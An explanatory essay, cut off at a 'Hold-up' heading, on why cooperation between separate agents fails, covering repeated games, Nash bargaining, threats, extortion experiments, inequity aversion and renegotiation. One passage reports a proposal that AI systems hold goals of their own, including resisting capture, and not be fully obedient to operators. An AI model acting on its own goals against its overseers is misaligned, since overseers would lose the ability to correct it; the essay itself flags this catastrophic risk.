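# Why cooperation between separate agents can break down: unequal outcomes, changing power and diverging goals

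## What is a symbiosis between separate agents?

A symbiosis is a lasting relationship between separate agents whose results depend on each other. In biology, where the word comes from, one example is the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, whose larva lives in the ovary of the fig and depends on it for food. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) began with this pair and proposed that people and computers might one day work together just as closely.

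Biologists also use "symbiosis" for relationships that harm one side, such as that between a tapeworm and its host. They call a symbiosis a *mutualism* if it leaves each party better off than it would be without the other, as with the fig and the wasp.

An agent here is anything whose behaviour an observer can usefully describe as aiming at some outcomes rather than others. People, firms, states and some AI systems qualify. Other organisms do too. A wasp intends nothing, but natural selection has shaped its behaviour towards survival and offspring, which biologists can treat as its payoffs. Two agents are separate when each has its own payoffs and can act without the other's consent.

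Separate agents can cooperate well for years before their cooperation breaks down. One may start to gain much more than the other or grow much stronger, or it may turn out that they cooperated only because it was convenient at the time. This happens to business partners and allied states, and people now worry that it could also happen between AI agents that work together, or between people and the AI they work with.

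An agent's goal is what it tries to bring about, and its interest is whichever action or arrangement serves that goal in present circumstances. A bakery that wants to make money has an interest in staying with its flour mill while that mill is the cheapest nearby. If a cheaper one opens, the bakery loses that interest, but its goal is still to make money.

If the baker also cared whether the miller prospered, the baker would be to some degree *aligned* with the miller. Alignment is the degree to which one agent's goals give weight to another's welfare or wishes. *Integration* is the degree to which the parties share payoffs, information, control and survival, and cannot leave separately. If the bakery and the mill merged into one company with one set of accounts, underpaying the mill would only move money within the company, regardless of how the baker felt about the miller.

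Now suppose the cheaper mill does open. The baker may negotiate a lower price with the miller, which changes the terms of their cooperation. The baker may leave, which ends it. Or the baker may stop caring how the miller fares, which is a change of goals. People often confuse these changes because someone who sees only that the bakery now pays less for flour can't tell whether the baker's goals have changed, and usually the new mill's lower price is enough to explain the difference.

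A partnership is *fragile* if a modest change in payoffs or power would alter its terms or end it. A fragile partnership may still last a long time if payoffs and power stay stable.

### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of why cooperation fails. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

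With numbers in place of prison terms, the game looks like this (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both defect and each gets 1, although each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

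This changes when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can use the current move to reward or punish what the other did earlier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. How well that works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. An impatient player has a low discount factor, and so, in effect, does a player who thinks the relationship may well end before the next round.

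Suppose that both players cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, for a total value of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total value of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The two totals are equal at δ = 1/2, and cooperating gives more above that value. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the prospect of losing the other's future cooperation no longer deters defection.

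An agreement of this kind is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party keeps it because doing so benefits that party more than breaking it would, even with no court or police to enforce it. This is the only kind of agreement available to figs and wasps, and very often to states.

Repetition doesn't always make cooperation possible, though. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that if both players know exactly how many rounds there will be, the repeated game has a single inefficient equilibrium, just like the one-shot game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. In the last round, there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players defect. Since both expect this, they also defect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Heavy discounting has a similar effect, as the example with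 δ = 0.4 shows. Even when the players are patient and there is no known end, cooperation isn't guaranteed. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate.

The same arithmetic shows precisely what it means for cooperation to be fragile. Two players with a discount factor of 0.55 cooperate under the payoffs above, because cooperating is worth about 6.7 to each and defecting about 6.2. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 6, defecting becomes worth about 7.2 and they stop cooperating. Two players with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep cooperating after the same change, because cooperating would still be worth much more to them than defecting. Both pairs would have behaved identically before the change, which is a reason to be careful about inferring much from a record of good cooperation.

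### How partners divide what they produce

The prisoner's dilemma fixes the payoffs in advance, but real partners usually have some influence over who gets what. Explaining how they settle this requires a theory of bargaining.

Suppose that A and B can produce 12 units together and 3 each alone. Cooperation creates a surplus of 6 units over what they would make separately, and any split that leaves both with more than 3 is better for both than no deal. That leaves a lot of possible deals. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one. He assumed two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and then laid down conditions that a solution should meet:

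- The parties should not settle on a deal if some other deal would make both better off.
- If their positions are perfectly symmetrical, they should gain equally.
- If they would choose a certain deal from a long list of options, they should still choose it from a shorter list that contains it.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies these conditions, given that the units used to measure each person's satisfaction are arbitrary. Under this rule, the parties choose the deal that maximises the *product* of their gains over what they would get without agreement. If A receives x of the 12 units, B receives 12 − x, and the product is (x − 3)(9 − x). The product is largest when each gets 6, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. A split of 7 and 5 gives 4 × 2 = 8, and a split of 8 and 4 gives 5 × 1 = 5.

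The equal split depends on both parties valuing a common currency in the same way. In Nash's example without money, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and the rule has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the numbers Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. These gains can't be compared with each other, because the rule would pick the same swap if all of Jack's numbers were doubled. Figs and wasps have no common currency, and it is far from obvious what one would be for a person and an AI system. Claims that one partner in such a pair "gains more" need some outside standard of comparison.

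In the example with A and B, each party's *no-interaction baseline*, *disagreement point* and *outside option* are all 3. The no-interaction baseline is what a party would have if the other did not exist. The disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails, including any harm the other then does to it. The outside option is what it can get by leaving for its best alternative. These three values can differ. If A has let its own tools rust while relying on B, it might make only 2 by leaving now, though it would still be making 3 if B had never existed.

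The gap between the baseline and the disagreement point matters most. Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases where neither party can affect the other without consent. In those cases the two are the same, because failed talks leave each party on its own. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where threats can play a role. Suppose that if the talks fail, A could wreck B's workshop without losing anything itself, leaving B at −5 and A still at 3, and that B believes the threat and has none of its own. Agreement now gives the pair 14 units more than disagreement would, and Nash's rule gives each party 7 more than its disagreement payoff, so A ends up with 10 and B with 2.

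B accepts, because 2 is better than −5. But B would have had 3 if A had never existed, so the relationship is no longer a mutualism, even though both parties act rationally and the agreement holds. A has *leverage*, the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to harm it.

Threats can use up resources even when nobody carries them out. Esteban and Sakovics describe the threat point as the outcome of some presumably wasteful interaction after disagreement. A strike or a fight would fit. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos study agents who put resources into "guns" in advance. These investments are irreversible and may improve the agents' own threat payoffs while shrinking what there is to share. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, uses "status quo" as another name for the disagreement point, whereas Buoncristiani,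 Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, treat the status quo and the threat point as separate and let the final bargain depend on both.

Nash's solution selects a deal on the assumption that the parties will keep it. Whether they will is again the question of repeated games. A bargain that would benefit both parties can fail because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep its terms later, which theorists call a *commitment problem*. For example, A and B might both prefer an even split for the next twenty years to no deal, but still fail to agree because B expects A to break the deal in year five.

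### Where the hope for human-AI symbiosis comes from

Licklider, a psychologist by training, made his proposal partly out of irritation with his own working day. In 1957 he tracked what he did during the hours he regarded as work and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he spent hours putting other people's measurements into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. So he imagined a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He distinguished this from older machinery, in which "there was only one kind of organism" and everything else was there to help.

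Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and he conceded that they would dominate in the distant future. He estimated that the partnership would be in use for perhaps 15 years, but said the figure might be 10 or 500. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". The fig comparison is also weaker than it looks. The wasp gets food from the tree, while Licklider's computers get nothing comparable, since people supply all the motivation. A machine cannot be a party to a mutualism, or have a reason to leave one, if it has nothing to gain or lose.

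Researchers have argued ever since about whether to build partners or tools. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the partner view to Licklider and the tool view to the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose 1962 report treated computers as part of a system for increasing human capability. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now defends the tool view and wants designers to build "supertools" and stop describing them as teammates. Tong reads Licklider as proposing a partnership of equals. That seems to overstate the equality, since Licklider expected the computer to have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching.

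Tong's review also finds that teams of humans and AI tend to do worse than AI alone on judgement and decision tasks, but tend to benefit from working together on creating content and formulating problems. In terms of the 12 units, a team that does worse than the AI alone has no surplus to divide, unless the human contributes something that the test doesn't measure.

A more recent argument for symbiosis, made in 2023, is that fully obedient AI would be dangerous. Much AI safety work aims at strict alignment, meaning AI that always tries to do what its operators want. If this succeeded with systems far more capable than any person, their operators would hold enormous power, and sooner or later somebody would abuse it to wage war or make a dictatorship permanent. Rules about access would give only limited protection, because an obedient system would not resist a leader who broke them, just as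 an army that puts loyalty to its commander above the law would not. The proposed solution is to give AI systems some goals of their own, including resistance to capture by any individual, and to embed them in society as durably as universities or constitutional courts. People would broadly satisfy the systems' preferences, and the systems would contribute to human welfare.

Such systems would still be aligned to some extent in the wider sense of the word, since their goals would have to give weight to human welfare, but they would not be obedient. That creates a risk, because nobody could foresee all the preferences they would end up with, and if those clashed badly with human welfare, the result would be the catastrophe that alignment research exists to prevent. Some theorists have tried to model whether exchange alone could keep humans well off beside far more capable AI, and others would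 rather merge humans and AI outright. Both groups face the difficulty that these systems, unlike Licklider's computers, would have payoffs of their own and might one day do better without people.

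## Why do unequal payoffs weaken cooperation?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both players got 3 per round from cooperating, so both needed the same patience to keep cooperating. Real partners rarely gain equally. When one gains less, cooperation lasts only if that partner still has enough reason to continue, however much the other gains.

### The partner who gains less sets the limit

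Game theorists label the payoffs with letters. R is what a player gets when both cooperate, P what it gets when both defect, and T what it gets by defecting against a cooperator. In the earlier example these were 3, 1 and 5. If any defection again leads both players to defect forever, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

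A lower R raises this threshold, because the player gains more by defecting now and loses less afterwards. Permanent retaliation is the harshest response available in this game, so if it can't deter a player from defecting, no milder response can.

The derivation works for one player at a time, so the two players can have different thresholds. Suppose A gets 3 from mutual cooperation and B gets only 2, perhaps because B does more of the work, and that T is 5 and P is 1 for both. To cooperate, A needs a discount factor of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, and B needs at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. If both have a discount factor of 0.65, A is willing to cooperate but B isn't, and A has no reason to cooperate with someone who will defect. Both end up with 1, when cooperation would have given A 3 and B 2.

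A can fix this by paying B 0.5 after every round in which both cooperate. Each then ends the round with 2.5, and both thresholds become (5 − 2.5)/(5 − 1) = 0.625. That is below 0.65, so both now cooperate. Even after the payment, A gets 2.5 per round instead of 1. A could cooperate and then withhold the payment, but if B treats that as a defection, A gains 0.5 once and loses the partnership, which is worse for A than defecting outright.

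Payments other than 0.5 can also work. At a discount factor of 0.65, each player needs at least 5 − 4 × 0.65 = 2.4 per round, and cooperation yields 5 between them, so any payment from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to sustain it. Below 0.625, no payment works because the players need more than 5 in total. At 0.9, each needs only 1.4, so A could end up with anything from 1.4 to 3.6. More patient players can cooperate more easily, but they also have a wider range of possible splits to disagree about.

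### Patient partners can keep very unequal deals

The general version of this point is the *folk theorem*. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) state that if players are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs that some sequence of moves would produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always defecting.

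That allows some very lopsided arrangements. In the original game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A alternates between cooperating and defecting, and any departure from this pattern leads both to defect forever. A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, B still does best by following the pattern. B is most tempted to defect in a round when A is due to cooperate, but defecting then is worth 14 to B in total, while sticking to the pattern is worth about 15.8.

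The reverse arrangement, with B on 4 and A on 1.5, would last just as well, as would 3 each or mutual defection. Two players can therefore agree that they should cooperate and still fight over which arrangement to adopt. Under Nash's bargaining rule, each would get 3, but the players don't have to follow that rule in the repeated game.

Inequality makes cooperation more fragile. In this game, the equal arrangement needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, while the unequal one needs about 0.84 because B would lose so little if cooperation ended. If the players' discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.7, only the equal arrangement would survive.

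### Extortion

In 2012 Press and Dyson discovered that one player can impose an unequal division without any open threat. Their *extortion strategies* look only at the previous round and then cooperate with some fixed probability. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, programmed a computer to play several such strategies against people. Its most extortionate one defected in the opening round and then followed these rules, shown here with the payoffs from the earlier example:

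| Previous round | Payoffs (program, partner) | Chance that the program cooperates next | Change from its previous move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 0.692 | −0.308 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0, 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5, 0 | 0.538 | +0.538 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the change in the program's cooperation, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the program can't keep becoming more or less cooperative forever. Mutual defection pays each player 1. Subtracting the partner's gain over 1 from a third of the program's gain over 1 gives −4/3, −13/3, 7/3 and 0 in the four rows. These are the numbers in the last column multiplied by 13/3, so this difference must also average zero over the game. The partner's average gain over mutual defection is therefore a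 third of the program's, whatever the partner does.

The partner can only choose how large both gains are. If the partner always cooperates, it averages about 1.9 and the program about 3.7. If it always defects, both get 1. A partner who cares only about money should therefore always cooperate. This works only if the extortionate program doesn't adapt to its partner, or at least adapts more slowly than its partner does. If both players use this strategy, neither ever cooperates and each gets 1.

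People were less compliant than that. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski recruited 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds without knowing who or what the opponent was. Half played against an extortionate program and half against a "generous" one, which also rewarded them for cooperating but was designed never to earn more than they did.

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. The two extortionate versions made €0.192 and €0.208 per round, and the two generous versions made €0.235 and €0.237. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7 per cent with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, even though this cost them money. Against the harsher program,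 a student who cut cooperation by 10 per cent lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program about €0.029.

Hilbe and colleagues think students cooperated less with the extortionate programs to punish unfairness, even though this lowered their own earnings. That is plausible, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. But much of the difference could also be explained by students simply copying the program's last move. The generous programs opened by cooperating and always answered cooperation with cooperation, while the extortionate ones opened by defecting. Students cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0 per cent of the time after it had defected, so students facing a program that defected often would probably have cooperated less even if they hadn't noticed who was earning more.

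The result also depends on the setting. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes experiments in which extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. After some learning, people cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. In a longer game, people have time to discover that giving in earns them more. People who know that their opponent is a fixed program also have little reason to punish it in the hope of changing its behavior.

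People also try to extort each other. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021), D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo found that subjects attempted extortion but succeeded only in games where it was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts broke down cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous ones and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. The extortionate players didn't become more cooperative even though their partners kept punishing them by defecting.

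Extortion seems to work better when one side already has more power. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player in each group a stronger position. In one treatment, this included the option of replacing a partner, and 13 of the 29 stronger players became extortioners. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents on average and their partners 16.1 cents, while stronger players who didn't extort earned 22.1 cents. The weaker players in this treatment didn't cooperate any less with extortioners, presumably because a player who can be replaced can't easily punish anyone.

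### Why people refuse deals that would pay them

The standard way to model someone who turns down money because another person is getting more comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They call the motive *inequity aversion*. For two people, i and j, with monetary payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, the satisfaction of i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

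αᵢ measures how much person i minds being behind, and βᵢ how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0, and that it is less than 1 because a person with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead over someone else.

Suppose a proposer offers to keep 8 of 10 units and give the responder 2. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder with an α of 0.5 values the offer at 2 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = −1. Refusing is worth 0, so the responder turns down the 2 units. An offer of 3 would be worth 3 − 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 1, so the same responder would accept it. More generally, a responder accepts any share of at least α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a quarter when α is 0.5 and is always less than half.

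Economists call this the ultimatum game and have run it in many countries and with quite high stakes. In Fehr and Schmidt's summary of the results, most proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent, hardly any offer less than 20 per cent, and responders often reject low offers. The formula also fits the German students. By cooperating less, they gave up €0.011 to shrink the gap between themselves and the program by €0.018, which is worthwhile for anyone with an α above roughly 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt think some people have an α as high as 4.

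Inequity aversion makes the earlier problem between A and B worse. B gets 2 from cooperation while A gets 3, so B's satisfaction is 2 − α. If α is 0.5, B's satisfaction is 1.5, and B's threshold rises from 0.75 to (5 − 1.5)/(5 − 1) = 0.875, assuming that B doesn't mind being ahead. If α is 1, B's satisfaction from cooperating is 1, the same as when both defect, so no amount of patience will make B cooperate, even though cooperation would double B's income. A's payment of 0.5 now both gives B more money and removes the gap that B resents.

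A partner who dislikes being ahead, by contrast, is easier to cooperate with. If B has a β of 0.25, defecting against A is worth only 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 3.75 to B, and the threshold falls from 0.875 to about 0.82. But Fehr and Schmidt expect the dislike of being ahead to be weaker than the dislike of being behind.

Very unequal outcomes are common in experimental markets, even among people who care about fairness. If several sellers compete for one buyer, a seller who refuses an unfair price loses the sale to another seller. Refusal is effective only against a partner who can't easily go elsewhere.

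Applying the model outside the laboratory requires some care. Fehr and Schmidt treat an equal split as fair because their subjects are strangers assigned roles at random. Business partners who have put in different amounts of work may have different ideas of what is fair. The formula also leaves out intentions, so it predicts the same anger at an unequal split whether the proposer chose it or had no alternative. Finally, it applies only to agents that compare themselves with others, whereas the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) applies to any agent with payoffs.

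### Unequal resources can make cooperation easier

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) showed in *Social dilemmas among unequals* that making partners as equal as possible is not necessarily best for cooperation when they differ in more than one respect.

In the main experiment, two players each receive an endowment every round and decide how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply each contribution by the contributor's productivity, and the players share the pot equally. With a productivity of 1.6, each unit contributed gives 0.8 to each player. The pair gains overall, but the contributor loses 0.2, so each player would rather let the other contribute.

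Hauser and colleagues proved that full contribution can last if and only if permanent retaliation is enough to deter every player from defecting, which is the condition used above. Suppose both players have a productivity of 1.6, but one starts each round with 75 units and the other with 25. If both contribute everything, each gets 80, a gain of 5 for the richer player and 55 for the poorer one. For the richer player, R is 80, P is 75, and T is 95 (the 75 kept plus half of the 40 produced by the other player's contribution). The richer player's threshold is therefore (95 − 80)/(95 − 75) = 0.75, while the poorer player's is about 0.08. If both had started with 50, both thresholds would have been 0.25.

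To test the theory, Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and paired them at random. The 203 pairs that finished each played at least 20 rounds, and the players knew each other's endowments and productivities. The table shows the average results for the first 20 rounds and the threshold of the player who was harder to keep cooperating. The surplus is the pair's total payoff minus its endowments.

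| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Higher threshold | Share contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | Above 1 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

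Unequal endowments on their own did a lot of damage. But when the more productive player also had the larger endowment, pairs contributed as much as equals did and produced the largest surplus of all. (In this treatment, "aligned" just means that the two inequalities run in the same direction.)

The less productive player is more tempted to hold back, because each unit they contribute returns only 0.65 to them, compared with 0.95 for the more productive player. Giving the less productive player a smaller endowment leaves them with less to hold back and their partner with more to withhold in retaliation. In the model, cooperation between players with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 is easiest when the more productive player's endowment is about 2.2 times the other's, which gives both players the same threshold of about 0.17. A's payment to B had a similar effect in the earlier example, lowering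 the threshold that was too high until it met the other, which had room to rise.

The gains are strikingly unequal under aligned inequality. If both players contribute everything, each gets 87.5, so the richer player gains 12.5 and the poorer one 62.5. Yet because both finish with the same amount, an inequity-averse player would have no reason to object. Whether an arrangement counts as equal therefore depends on whether one compares final amounts or gains. Whether cooperation lasts depends less on either comparison than on whether the partner with the weaker incentive to cooperate still has a strong enough one.

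Under misaligned inequality, full contribution would give each player 72.5, which is less than the 75 that the richer player started with. The richer player would therefore lose by it, however patient they were, and richer players contributed only 39.7 per cent of their endowments. But in 12.4 per cent of rounds, both players still cooperated by contributing exactly 25 units, which was all the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had. Each player gains 15 from this smaller deal, and the higher of their two thresholds is about 0.37, so both had reason to keep to it.

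Giving the more productive partner more resources helps only up to a point. Hauser and colleagues also proved that cooperation always fails if one partner holds nearly everything, because the other then has almost nothing to retaliate with. Choosing the right split requires knowing how productive each partner is, which is much harder outside an experiment.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in person with 550 students in Beijing. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus and misaligned inequality the smallest, so the finding has now held in two rather different groups of people. Both players gave everything in 43.5 per cent of rounds under aligned inequality, compared with 18.3 per cent under misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality also produced the largest surplus when people played in fours, although the two kinds of inequality then led to similar contributions.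 Both experiments kept partners together. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, instead studied people who could choose their partners. More productive people prefer to work with each other, so the advantages of the better-off can accumulate.

Wang and colleagues also found a kind of game in which unequal endowments always did harm, even when they matched productivity. In this game, each player gets a fixed reward of 20 only if the pair's contributions reach a threshold. Suppose the players are equally productive, have endowments of 36 and 12, and must contribute 24 between them. The richer player may think it fair for each to give 12. Each would then gain 8, but the poorer player would give up its whole endowment. The poorer player may think it fair for each to give half of its endowment, which is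 18 and 6. The richer player would then gain 2 and the poorer one 14. Both deals are equilibria, and both leave each player better off than contributing nothing. But if each player gives what it thinks is fair, they contribute 12 and 6, miss the threshold and lose their contributions.

In the linear game, where every contribution adds to the pot, giving everything is an obvious goal, and each player can reciprocate the other's contribution. The threshold game has no such obvious goal, and a player who gives more may only encourage the other to give less. Pairs with unequal endowments failed most often in the early rounds and then improved, so many eventually settled on a division. Unequal groups of four kept missing the threshold at a high rate throughout the game.

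## What happens to the agreement when one partner becomes stronger?

A and B from the earlier bargaining example produce 12 units together and 3 each alone, and they split the 12 equally. Suppose A becomes able to produce 7 alone, while B's output alone and their joint output stay the same. They still produce more together (12 units) than separately (7 + 3 = 10). But an equal split gives A only 6, less than A can now produce alone, so that split may not last.

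### How a better alternative changes the split

If the 7 counts as A's disagreement point, the surplus falls from 6 units to 2. Nash's rule gives each party its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so A gets 8 and B gets 4. Every extra unit A can make alone moves half a unit from B to A.

This continues until A can make 9 alone and there is no surplus left. If A can make 9.5 alone, the two produce 12.5 apart and only 12 together, so separating is efficient. No split of the 12 would make both want to stay, because A would need at least 9.5, leaving B with 2.5, and B can make 3 alone. B still ends up with less than the 6 it had before, but not every ending of this kind is a failure of cooperation.

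A can become stronger without hurting B. If the skill that lets A make 7 alone also raised their joint output from 12 to 16, the surplus would still be 6, and A would get 10 and B 6. Under Nash's rule, B loses only if A's alternative rises by more than their joint output does.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call it naive to treat A's alternative as a disagreement point. They model bargaining as a series of moves by players who each do what is best for them, and conclude that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise take it. Suppose A gets 6 under the equal split and could get 5 elsewhere. A would lose 1 by leaving, so B can ignore any threat to leave. If A could get 7 elsewhere, B has to offer 7 to keep A, but has no reason to offer more.

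| A's alternative | Split if it is A's disagreement point (A, B) | Split if it is only an outside option (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| 5 | 7, 5 | 6, 6 |
| 7 | 8, 4 | 7, 5 |
| 9.5 | They separate: 9.5, 3 | They separate: 9.5, 3 |

Which column applies depends largely on what A can do during the dispute. If A can work alone at the higher rate in the meantime, A loses little by waiting and can hold out for 8. If A can get the 7 only by leaving for good, perhaps to join another partner, the offer gives A no income during the dispute and only sets a minimum for A's share.

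In the experiment by Binmore and colleagues, the outside-option principle predicted deals better than the conventional approach. But in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) also varied the players' discount factors, the chance that bargaining would be cut short and who moved first, and their results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to differ between conditions in the way the theory predicted, so the theory seems better at predicting which way a deal will move than the exact split.

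The same reasoning applies when the alternative to a deal is a fight. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes a case in which two sides contest a resource, know each other's strength and gain nothing by striking first. If they divide the resource in proportion to their strength, each prefers its share to war, so the division is self-enforcing. Because both sides lose something by fighting, the division can also survive small changes in strength. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory, the winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of it by fighting. A state whose chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent can expect the equivalent of 45 per cent of the territory from a war, so it still prefers its half. If its chance rises to 70 per cent, it can expect 60 per cent, so only a larger share will satisfy it. Its rival may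 attack before that happens, to prevent the shift.

### Moving the terms just enough

Partners whose fortunes keep changing need terms that can change repeatedly. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) works out the best arrangement for households that help each other through bad years. No household can bind itself to help in the future (this is the "limited commitment"), so the arrangement has to be self-enforcing. A household that refuses to help loses all future help and may also face a social penalty, such as disgrace in the village.

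Households that dislike risk would ideally keep their shares of the total harvest fixed, regardless of which one had a good year. If either can leave, the best arrangement keeps last year's shares as long as both prefer to stay. When one would rather leave, its share rises just enough that it stays, and the new shares continue until one of them would again rather leave.

In one of their examples, two households have the same normal income, say 10 sacks of grain, and each has a one-in-ten chance of losing half of it in any year. Under full insurance, a household with 10 sacks gives 2.5 to a household with 5, so that both have 7.5. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption and there are no social penalties, full insurance can last only if the households' discount factor is above about 0.965. Below about 0.855, they can't sustain any help.

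At 0.95, a lucky household would rather keep its 10 sacks and lose all future help than give away 2.5. In the model, it will give about 2.35, which leaves it with 51 per cent of the 15 sacks. It keeps the same share of the combined harvest in later years, so in a normal year, when each household harvests 10, it receives about 0.2 of a sack from the other, much like a loan repayment. The roles reverse the next time the other household alone has a good harvest.

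A household therefore keeps its better terms after losing the advantage that earned them. A similar rule would leave A and B with 6 each when A's outside option rose to 5, change the split to 7 for A and 5 for B when the option rose to 7, and keep that split if the option fell back to 5. Cooperation survives here because the terms change. If the two households had insisted on equal shares, their arrangement would have collapsed the first time only one of them had a bad harvest.

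Each household gives partly because it may need help itself one day. A household that was sure it would never have another bad harvest would behave more like an insurance company and would have to be paid for its help. Giving everyone better alternatives to the agreement can also do harm. Ligon and colleagues cite earlier work on compulsory public insurance, which makes life easier for households that break their promises. It can reduce private help so much that the insurance's overall effect on welfare is unclear.

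Ligon and colleagues tested the model on records of 106 households in three villages in southern India from 1976 to 1981. If the households in a village fully insured each other, a change in one household's share of the village's income wouldn't affect its share of consumption. If they didn't help each other at all, its consumption share would change by the same amount as its income share. The table shows the change in consumption share as a percentage of the change in income share.

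| Village | Observed response | Response predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 28% | 12.5% |
| Shirapur | 12% | 12.5% |
| Kanzara | 13% | 13% |

The model fits two villages very well, but in Aurepalle consumption followed income more than twice as closely as the model predicts. Ligon and colleagues also chose the model's parameters to fit changes in consumption in these same villages, so the matches are weaker evidence than successful forecasts would be. The fitted social penalties were close to zero, which suggests that fear of losing future help may be enough to keep people giving.

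This version of the model predicted more inequality than there was, especially among the richest households. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to levels of consumption instead, it predicted inequality more accurately but also predicted that consumption would hardly respond to income. They suggest that the model may misdescribe attitudes to risk, or may be wrong because it ignores savings and the lower cost per person of living in a large household. Another possibility, which they didn't test, is that richer households dislike inequality and so don't press their advantage as far as they could.

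### Hold-up

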